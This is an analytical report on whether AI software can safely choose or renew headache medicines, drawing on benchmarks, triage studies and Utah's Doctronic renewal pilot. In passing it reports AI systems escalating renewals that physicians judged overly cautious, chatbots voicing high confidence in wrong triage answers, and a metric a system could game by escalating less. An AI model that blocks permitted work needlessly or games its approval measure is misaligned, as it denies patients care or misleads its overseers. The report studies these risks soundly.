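| 39 written reviews of a prescription | 25 to 32 points out of 100 | 43 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The middle row exaggerates the gap, because there were only ten questions and a partly right answer scored zero. On a measure that gives partial credit, the pharmacists scored between 0.74 and 0.77 out of 1, and the best models scored above 0.94.

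The written reviews are closest to real work. Each question described a patient and a prescription, and the reviewer had to name the type of error, from a list of 14, and propose a correction. The score was

total = 0.4 × error type + 0.6 × correction,

and a wrong error type meant a total of zero. Strict scoring partly explains why everyone did badly, but a reviewer who earns 43 points out of 100 is hardly a safe last check, even if the pharmacists earned fewer.

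The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. Progress had already been fast. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 scored 5.23 for prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90.

The larger problem is that the cases came from textbooks, which supply the facts about the patient. In Iran and Saudi Arabia, pharmacists failed mainly because they didn't ask for the facts or didn't apply what they knew during a short visit. RxBench can't show whether a model would have asked about the bicycle accident. Its results do suggest that a language model could take over some of the review of a complete record, but fixed rules already do that part fairly well.

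A second model is a weaker check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues infer that the top models do so from the lack of a significant difference between their scores. Similar scores don't establish this, because two models can each get 86% of questions right and fail on different ones. Anyone who wants to use one model to check another needs to count how often both miss the same error.

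### Is the pharmacist a sufficient backstop?

The case for relying on pharmacists is that they didn't write the order, may meet the patient, and can refuse to supply the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that a text conversation with software doesn't reproduce a face-to-face conversation at a pharmacy.

If pharmacists catch half of the dangerous orders that reach them, which is roughly how often they gave a warning in the *Tribune*'s test, their check halves the risk to patients. That makes it worth having, but software that posed ten times the acceptable risk on its own would still pose five times the acceptable risk with a pharmacist checking its orders.

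Even that calculation is too generous if the pharmacist and the software work from the same record. If Carla's software renews her 10 mg rizatriptan alongside propranolol, the pharmacy's computer has a good chance of catching the mistake, because both drugs are on her list. But if she takes propranolol for angina and it isn't on her list, the software and the pharmacist will probably both miss the problem. Software that checks the record thoroughly will already have removed most of the errors a pharmacist could find there, so the pharmacist mainly adds what comes out in conversation with the patient.

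That conversation may not happen. In 22% of the French cases, someone other than the patient made the request. Medicines can also arrive by post. Under the federal rule, each state decides whether pharmacists must offer counselling on refills as well as new prescriptions, so Carla might get a routine renewal without speaking to anyone.

Pharmacists also have little time for each prescription. They told the *Tribune*'s reporters that they fill hundreds a day, according to Northern Public Radio. A pharmacist who fills 300 in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each one, including counting the tablets and dealing with insurance. Reporter Ray Long says in NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016) that pharmacists see so many computer warnings that they become immune to them. An AI service that made renewals easier would presumably send them more prescriptions.

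A pharmacist may also check an order less closely because somebody seems to have approved it already. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without examining it, especially under time pressure. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* (Gregory and Austin, 2025) describes how professionals can lose skills and approve a system's suggestions by rote, until human oversight is "merely theatrical".

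The *Tribune*'s prescriptions came from a real physician, and more than half of the pharmacies supplied them without an adequate warning. Trust in the physician could explain this, but overwork could explain it equally well. A pharmacist might check an order more carefully if they knew that software had made the decision, but they would have no reason to if the order carried only a physician's name, as Utah's arrangement would allow.

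A pharmacist's power to refuse is also less useful when no prescriber knows the patient. A pharmacist with doubts about Carla's dose would normally ring her doctor, who could explain why she takes propranolol. The physician who approved the software's protocol may never have heard of her. The pharmacist may then have to either refuse, leaving her without her medicine, or supply it with the doubt unresolved.

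A pharmacist's review is a useful safeguard for software that prescribes, but it isn't sufficient. The check would be stronger if the service told the pharmacist that software had made the decision and which facts it had used, and if the pharmacist had a short list of questions and time to ask them before handing over the medicine. The pharmacist would then be repeating the clinician's check, and somebody would have to pay for it.

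### Refills without the prescriber

Pharmacists in most US states can give emergency refills when they can't reach the prescriber after a good-faith effort. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict these refills to declared states of emergency. Utah's rule covers medicines that the patient is currently using and the pharmacy has on file, except controlled substances such as opioids. The pharmacist can supply enough for 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed.

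Carla could therefore get more rizatriptan on a Saturday night without a doctor's approval. This arrangement is a reasonable precedent for letting software work without the full record, but a weak one for letting it work without a clinician, because a pharmacist makes the decision.

The emergency supply is also a stopgap. If a cardiologist diagnosed Carla's angina last month, one emergency refill exposes her to one more batch of tablets before somebody contacts her doctor. Software using the same fill record could make the same mistake at every renewal. A rule that let software give one short refill and then required a clinician to review the case would be much closer to what pharmacists may do now.

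### Approval according to risk

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, from the pharmacy and research departments of a hospital in Costa Rica, proposed in August 2026 that the amount of human review should depend on how much harm an action could do, how reversible it is and how much monitoring it needs. A pharmacist would review the software's medication-related output, and a prescriber would also review high-risk actions, such as starting a treatment, changing a dose or substituting one drug for another. They would never let AI independently start, stop or substantially change certain treatments, including anticoagulants, insulin and opioids.

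The proposal deals with several weaknesses of a nominal check. The software would have to show the data and assumptions behind each recommendation, and list any missing facts, such as kidney function or allergy details, that could change it. The health system would record the software's recommendation separately from what the professional authorised, so that investigators could later see who changed what. Pharmacists would have the authority to restrict or halt the system, and hospitals would assess the extra workload before introducing it. According to the paper, nobody has validated the framework prospectively.

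The framework fits headache medicines awkwardly. It grades the risk of the drug action, but Dev needs someone to assess his headache. If his red flag goes unnoticed, two professionals could approve a harmless dose of paracetamol while he needs an ambulance. Carla's renewal isn't on the framework's lists of lower-risk or higher-risk functions, though a pharmacist would presumably still review it. Read literally, the framework treats recommending paracetamol to Ana as starting a treatment, so a pharmacist and a prescriber would both have to approve a medicine that she can buy at a supermarket.

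## How well do current AI systems choose medicines and recognise emergencies?

The more often the software is wrong, the more a pharmacist or other reviewer has to catch. With a headache request, it could pick a medicine that is unsafe for Ben or Carla, or fail to send Dev to hospital. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly with written cases that already contain the relevant facts. Fewer studies have used real records or people, and those have found problems that tests with written cases miss.

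### Reviews of real patients' medicines

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, could find problems in the medicines that patients in north-west England were already taking. An experienced clinician judged the model's findings for 277 patients, many of whom the researchers had picked because their treatment was complicated or risky.

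The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, along with 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. But it correctly identified every problem in only 121 of the 206, and it proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. So about a third of the patients with a real problem got a fully correct review. The paper's overall figure of 46.9% is higher because it includes the 59 patients without a problem whom the model correctly did not flag.

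Software that acts without a clinician also needs to choose the right action. Suppose it notices that ibuprofen and apixaban are a dangerous combination for Ben. It could tell him to take paracetamol instead, or to stop the apixaban, which would put him at risk of the clots the drug is meant to prevent. A test that only checked whether the software had spotted the interaction would give both answers full marks.

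Normand and colleagues sorted the model's 178 failures into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting in spite of uncertainty | 51 | Withholding methotrexate from a patient who also took an NSAID, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline to a patient it didn't suit | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how British care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
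| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Claiming that a brand of angina drug contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| Taking steps in an unsafe order | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging a replacement |

Wrong facts, which made up 14% of the failures, are the only type that could mostly be fixed by looking things up in a reliable drug database. Some of the other failures matter less for headache, since software that picks a single painkiller doesn't have to plan how to withdraw an antidepressant. But acting despite uncertainty matters a great deal. If the reason for taking propranolol isn't in Carla's record, the system should find out what it is.

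The model in this study processed each record only once, without doctors' notes, and could not ask questions. Its instructions also required specific actions, which the researchers accept may have made it overconfident. A better-designed system might therefore avoid some of these failures.

A clinician also judged how much harm the faulty recommendations would have caused if somebody had followed them without review. Nearly half would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and about one in twelve moderate harm or, in one case, possibly severe harm. In that case the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without taking into account that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate.

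The perfect detection score is not fully reliable. The clinician saw the model's answer before making a judgment, which makes agreement more likely. The model's answers also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the same records ten times, the model flagged a previously flagged patient again 96.4% of the time, so a typical rerun would miss about 7 of the 206. Previously unflagged patients stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. A service that runs the software once per request would therefore give some patients a different answer on another day, even if their records hadn't changed.

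The reviews were also worse for patients who took more medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for people on 15 or more.

### Written cases

RxSafeBench tests the choice of a medicine more directly, and no model scored above 38% on it for drug interactions. Zhao and colleagues generated 2,443 consultations between a doctor and a patient and asked the models to choose from three drugs after each one. One has nothing to do with the symptoms, one would treat them but is unsafe for this patient, and one is meant to be both effective and safe. In Ben's case, the options might be an antacid, ibuprofen and paracetamol.

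The models did better on contraindications, where the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe drug in 59% of cases. On interactions, the eight models averaged 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so something probably drew them towards a wrong option. They were most likely drawn to the drug that treats the symptoms but is unsafe, a mistake that would hurt Ben.

Errors in the answer key may also have lowered the scores. A program treated a drug as safe if the database did not list the relevant risk for it, so a gap in the database could make an unsafe drug the "right" answer. GPT-4 scored the cases for quality, and the paper reports no clinician checking them. Because the models tested are also old, the low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

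In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for a Chinese model they trained with medical safety in mind. The model and five doctors in their first two years after qualifying answered the same 30 written cases. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist then rated the anonymised answers from 1 to 5. The average rating for medical correctness was 4.73 for the model and 4.53 for the doctors, too close to separate them. The model did better on medication safety, consistency with guidelines and usefulness, with a median rating of 5 on each, compared with 4 for the doctors.

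All these cases contained a medication hazard, such as a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, so the study can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone like Ana. The cases also listed the patient's current medicines and main test results. Before acting on the model's answers, a service would need to know how many would have injured someone, and an average rating doesn't show that.

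There is less evidence about headache itself. *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions* put 25 common questions to four chatbots and had neurologists rate the answers. The chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy, and differed most clearly in how well they identified their sources and communicated uncertainty. The study covers only informing people, the lowest of the four levels of power. A chatbot can explain what a triptan does without knowing that Carla takes propranolol, but it can't safely choose her dose without knowing that. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* addresses the harder task of detecting red flags, but its system is meant to assist primary care clinicians, who would still make the decision.

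Better scores may not lead to healthier patients either. Normand and colleagues describe a study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with access to an AI "safety net" made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The differences in patient outcomes were modest and not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial in Kenya, enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the result was compatible with a modest benefit or with none. The trial found no sign that the help was unsafe. Because clinicians made the decisions in both groups, this is reassuring about software that assists them but doesn't show that software can safely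 replace their check.

### Telling people how urgently they need help

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases. The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

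*Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), but those responses came from only four cases covering two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of the service's 128 responses were under-triage errors.

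Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. If so, it would probably send Dev to hospital, because a sudden headache that is the worst of his life is close to a textbook description of an emergency. A headache that has been getting slowly worse since a fall two weeks ago might be harder for it to recognise as urgent.

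The advice can also change when family or friends play down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without their opinion and in 13.3% with it. The effect was not significant in the clear cases.

The opposite error affects people like Ana. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, the service told 65% to see a doctor. The figure was 95% when patients described only their symptoms and 34% when the case also included measurements and test results. People who ask for a headache tablet rarely have recent blood tests. If the same pattern held for headache, the software would refer nearly all mild cases to clinicians, and there would be little point in allowing it to work without them.

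A safeguard inside a language model can be unpredictable. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger. A fixed rule triggered by the suicidal thoughts alone would have shown the banner every time.

### Does the format of the test cause the errors?

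Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that Ramaswamy's test resembles an exam more than a consultation. The test told the service to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro's team ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

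| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with the original exam rules | 17% |
| Original, without the exam rules | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The same models therefore looked more than twice as dangerous on the rewritten cases when they answered in prose than when they picked a letter. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

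All of the free-text answers counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, but most were more urgent than that suggests. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers. They scored the main recommendation and did not take into account the conditions attached to it. A physician who reviewed a small sample considered most of the answers safe and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case required an emergency department.

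This is a good defence of a chatbot that gives advice, because the patient can reply with the reading. But it doesn't fully address the worry about software that authorises or releases medicine, which also has to turn a hedged paragraph into a single action. The rule it uses to do that could make it safe or dangerous. A cautious rule would block the tablet whenever the model's answer advised seeing a doctor, whether urgently or not. Under that rule, none of the under-triaged answers in this study would have led to a sale. But if the answer advised Dev to see someone tomorrow, the rule would not get him to hospital any faster.

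Developers therefore need to test the system in the format they intend to use, because multiple-choice results may understate or overstate how well a conversational product performs.

### Newer models and their confidence

Newer models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about respiratory problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 8 and Grok 11. The best model identified all the warning signs in 44 of the 50. These rates can't be applied to headache, but the gap between the models suggests that a service's safety could depend heavily on which model it uses.

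If a model reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, the service could escalate those cases and handle the rest itself. LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to escalate whenever confidence is low depends on this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were high. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high each time, so a service that escalated only when the chatbot reported low confidence would have missed all 23.

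Developers can also estimate uncertainty by running the same case several times, and escalate the case if the answers differ. This would catch some of the inconsistency that Normand and colleagues found, but not an error that the model makes every time.

### What happens when people describe their own symptoms

All of these urgency tests gave the model a finished description of the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public describe the problem. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a persistent headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they were worried about. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or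 whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as those using one, and named a relevant condition more often.

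Some of the drop occurred before the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. This may be partly because users did not always ask for a list of possible conditions, but users also left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

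The rest of the drop occurred after the models replied. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking out the right ones. Software that chose the medicine itself would avoid much of this second loss, because it would not leave the choice to the user, but the first loss would remain.

Two participants were given a scenario like Dev's, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and described it in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers chose this pair as an extreme example, so it doesn't show how often such contradictions occur. But the wrong answer could have killed a real patient, who could not have known that someone else had received the opposite advice.

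Bean and colleagues also tested for these problems by having a second language model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both better than the real people. Their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, probably because the simulated patients behaved too uniformly. With most combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten.

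The study has important limits. The participants were healthy volunteers working from a written description. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to pay attention, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type much. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

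### Which errors could a better model remove?

A written case overstates performance because its author has already decided which facts matter and included them. The effect on accuracy can be written as

share of right choices = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the share of conversations in which the crucial fact comes out, a is the software's accuracy when it has that fact, and b is its accuracy when it does not. In a complete written case, p is 1, so the test measures only a.

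For people like Ben, b is close to zero, because ibuprofen is a reasonable choice if the software has no information about the apixaban or the wheeze. As an invented example, suppose the software chooses correctly 95% of the time when it has the crucial fact, and gets that fact in 70% of conversations. It will then choose correctly for about 67% of these patients. Raising its accuracy with the fact to 99% increases this only to 69%, while getting the fact in 95% of conversations increases it to 90% without any improvement in medical knowledge. A higher exam score may therefore do little for the patients most at risk.

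Better models should avoid many of the errors that occur even when the facts are available. They are likely to make fewer factual mistakes about drugs, misread fewer records and answer similar messages more consistently. Fixed rules and a drug database can deal with some of the remaining errors, such as the false claim that a heart medicine contains clopidogrel.

Better models could also ask better questions. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, only 37% of answers asked the patient a direct question, although 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. Software can require answers about other medicines, allergies and the onset of the headache before it recommends anything, instead of relying on the model to ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive prewritten answers. Such a test could show whether the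 software asks Ben about his other medicines, but only a trial with real people would show whether they understand the question and answer it correctly.

Even good questions will not reveal some facts, such as an undiscovered sensitivity to aspirin or swelling at the back of the eye. Someone who wants a particular drug can also mislead the system. A better model may recognise more often that it needs a blood test, an examination or a reliable record, but it can't supply the missing information.

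## What happened where software was allowed to decide?

People with diabetes already let software choose doses of a dangerous drug. In *automated insulin delivery*, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program uses the readings to set how much insulin a pump gives. A clinician prescribes the system and chooses its settings, but nobody approves the individual doses. The sensor quickly reveals when a dose was too small or too large. The program can make up for too small a dose by giving more insulin, but it can't take insulin back, so after too large a dose it has to stop the pump and warn the patient.

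No headache medicine gives software this kind of feedback. If Carla's migraine fades after a tablet, it may have faded without one. If rizatriptan narrows an artery in her heart, no sensor reports it to the program that renewed her prescription. People have to judge the program's decision another way, usually by asking whether a clinician would have made the same one.

The TACTiC trial used that approach with a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A web questionnaire decided whether people could buy the drug, and researchers compared its decisions with clinicians' judgement. The task was narrow because it involved only one drug and everyone could be asked the same questions. High cholesterol is also not an emergency, so anyone wrongly turned away could see a doctor the following week.

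Utah also measures its software against clinicians, but the software there renews about 190 different medicines.

### A renewal from start to finish

Doctronic, the company with Utah's first agreement, had run a health chatbot since 2023 and sold video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the company's renewals programme. Despite the word "draft", the company and two state agencies signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. Many accounts date the agreement to January 6, 2026, when the state announced it in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

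Under the agreement, a renewal goes through six steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts. If it finds a more recent one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates.
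4. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates.
6. The prescription goes to a pharmacy that the patient has chosen.

The software may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they have to see a clinician, in person or by video. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a clinician.

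The prescription carries a physician's name, but Doctronic must also tell the pharmacist that an AI system generated it. The pharmacist can send any doubtful renewal to one of the company's physicians. The disclosure removes one reason for a pharmacist to trust the order too much, although it doesn't provide more time to check it.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that a renewal costs the patient $4. It also reported that Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Politico that the software checks more things than a doctor usually does in an appointment and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The first claim is plausible, because many doctors approve renewals without asking the patient anything. Supporting the second would require comparing how many patients the software and doctors each harm, and the results from Utah don't include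 that comparison.

The workflow can catch the dosing problem in Carla's request. Her bottle and her pharmacy record both list 10 mg of rizatriptan, so the third step finds no conflict. The fourth step should find that she also takes propranolol, which lowers the safe dose of rizatriptan to 5 mg. Because the software may not change a dose, it then has to escalate the request.

If Carla's prescription were already for 5 mg, the remaining danger would be that she takes propranolol for angina. The software must verify what condition a doctor prescribed the medicine she wants to renew for, but the agreement doesn't require it to ask the same about her other medicines. The software also asks about new medical events and recent changes in long-term illnesses, but these questions would reveal the angina only if it was recent or Carla thought it worth mentioning.

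Renewing a prescription for a set number of days also suits rizatriptan poorly. Ninety days of a daily blood-pressure drug is 90 tablets, but the amount of a migraine drug Carla needs over that time depends on how often she has attacks. Software that treated her last quantity as normal could keep supplying enough tablets for the overuse that causes her headaches.

Someone in Dev's position might also use this software if he had an old migraine prescription and assumed this was another attack. The agreement provides for a system that identifies red flags and brings urgent cases to a physician immediately. That is better than renewing the prescription, but he needs an ambulance, and the software could tell him so without waiting for a physician.

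### How long do physicians check every renewal?

The signed agreement reduces the clinician's check in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter |

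The Utah Office of AI Policy's FAQ describes only two phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and in the second, the software may send it there directly. This is consistent with the agreement, whose second and third phases differ only in how much physicians review afterwards.

The dispute about the number 250 arose because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement required review for the first 250 patients in total. According to the FAQ, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The office doesn't say when the rule changed, but Becker's Hospital Review already described 250 reviews per class of medicine in January 2026.

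This is considerably stricter. The signed formulary sorts its medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, the first phase requires 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. A class of rarely renewed drugs could stay under full review for a long time.

Grouping works less well for migraine. The signed formulary lists rizatriptan under "Mental Health and Brain Health", along with antidepressants and dementia drugs. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, a later list on the company's website, puts it under "Pain & Inflammation" with ibuprofen and muscle relaxants. Either group could reach 250 prescriptions without a physician having reviewed any renewal for a migraine patient. In that case, nobody would have tested whether the software asks about angina or counts headache days.

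The agreement also sets no pass mark for what Doctronic must measure in the first phase, which includes how often the software approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. Counting approvals as a measure of success is a little awkward in a safety test, because a program can raise its approval rate by escalating fewer requests. The office says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing this.

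Under another term, Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, with no direct patient contact. This shows what the state expects of physicians once the first phase ends.

Doctors checked every decision made by Doctronic's software in Utah for at least the first half of 2026, although the company's website describes the software as having authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of AP's July report, describes these checks and states that the company hoped to go fully automatic soon. The results Utah has published so far therefore come from software whose renewals a physician had to approve.

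### The headache medicines on the list

The signed formulary has 192 entries. Becker's Hospital Review reported that it excluded "pain management drugs", which presumably meant opioids, because the formulary has a whole class for inflammation and pain. These are the entries that matter most for headache:

- paracetamol
- nine NSAIDs, including ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac, with aspirin listed separately among the drugs that affect clotting
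- rizatriptan
- rimegepant, a newer migraine drug that works differently from the triptans
- propranolol, with migraine among its listed uses
- butalbital with paracetamol and caffeine, for headache and migraine.

Apixaban was also on the list. The same software could therefore renew both drugs in Carla's dangerous combination, and both in Ben's if a doctor had once prescribed him ibuprofen. It checks for interactions each time, but these two pairs are a good reason to test that check with headache medicines in particular.

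The butalbital combination was an odd choice for automatic renewal. A patient who has become dependent on it, or who takes it too often, may ask for more because the overuse is causing the headaches. The software might classify that patient as a success, based on a long-standing prescription, a diagnosis and a report that the tablets help. Refusing the renewal is also dangerous, because it could force a heavy user to stop abruptly. A clinician therefore needs to see this patient whether the software would have approved or refused the renewal.

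Utah later removed the combination from the formulary, along with flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The office's FAQ lists both removals without giving reasons. The office had explained the case against flecainide in its memorandum of May 6, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of that kind, but the memorandum includes no similar explanation for butalbital. The Insider's summary of the AP report mentions that several drugs came off the list after safety complaints, but it describes only the heart-rhythm drug.

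The counts suggest that butalbital was removed first, possibly before any patient could ask for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in the memorandum that outside experts recommended removing several medicines and that this was done before the launch. Becker's Hospital Review reported a total of 190 in January, two fewer than in the signed version. Doctronic's later list also has 190, and it still includes flecainide but not butalbital. If butalbital was removed before the launch, the reviewers caught the problem in time.

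The law on controlled drugs helps explain how the combination got onto a list that excluded controlled substances. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy explained in its 2019 *Regulatory Update for Products Containing Butalbital* that butalbital with aspirin and caffeine was in schedule III, a federal category of controlled substances. Butalbital with paracetamol and caffeine was not, because the federal Drug Enforcement Administration had exempted such products. That year, Iowa made every butalbital product a controlled substance within the state.

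So the same sedative could be controlled or not depending on the painkiller mixed with it and the state where the patient lived. Under such an exemption, software that excluded drugs by their legal schedule would have blocked the version with aspirin and allowed the version with paracetamol, even though the aspirin causes neither the dependence nor the medication-overuse headache.

### The study in Doctronic's proposal

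Doctronic supported its proposal to the state with *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study that compared the software's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, and the company reported that the software had invented no clinical facts. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Oskowitz, are among the study's authors. The company released it in July 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

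The diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, but the treatments differed in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the software and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but recommended compatible treatment. This is common with minor illness. A doctor who diagnoses tension-type headache and a program that diagnoses migraine may both suggest paracetamol, and the disagreement does no harm. But if both had missed a bleed and recommended paracetamol and rest, that would also count as a match.

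Expert reviewers preferred the software's performance in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. Doctronic's summary for the state doesn't include how often they preferred the clinician's, so readers can't tell from the figure which of the two was better overall.

A larger problem is that the study tested a different task. It covered urgent care, where the patient arrives with a new complaint and the software has to work out what is wrong. In a renewal, someone else has already made the diagnosis, and the software has to detect what has changed since. The 99.2% figure therefore has little bearing on whether the software would detect that Carla had developed angina.

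### The first five months

Utah has since published results for the renewals themselves. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the other 31% of escalations overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that either the first or a second reviewer agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals.

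The table applies these percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests.

| Outcome | Requests out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
| First reviewer agrees | 655 |
| First or second reviewer agrees | 698 |
| Software escalates | 280 |
| Reviewer agrees that the case needed a physician | 193 |
| Reviewer thinks the escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Without a physician's prior approval, the software would have sent all 720 prescriptions to pharmacies, including 65 for which the first reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Most of those 65 patients might have been fine. The state had the disagreements graded for risk, and the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The grades are estimates of what could have happened, because a physician was there to step in.

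The 97% figure is counted in a way that favors the software, because a second reviewer can raise it by siding with the software but can't lower it by siding against it. It is still fair to take disagreement between doctors into account. If two doctors would differ over one renewal in ten, software can't be expected to satisfy both of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another.

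Reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information didn't include why Carla takes propranolol, the reviewing physician wouldn't know and would probably approve the renewal, and the case would be counted as an agreement. The state was therefore measuring a weaker check than an ordinary consultation, in which the physician can ask for missing information.

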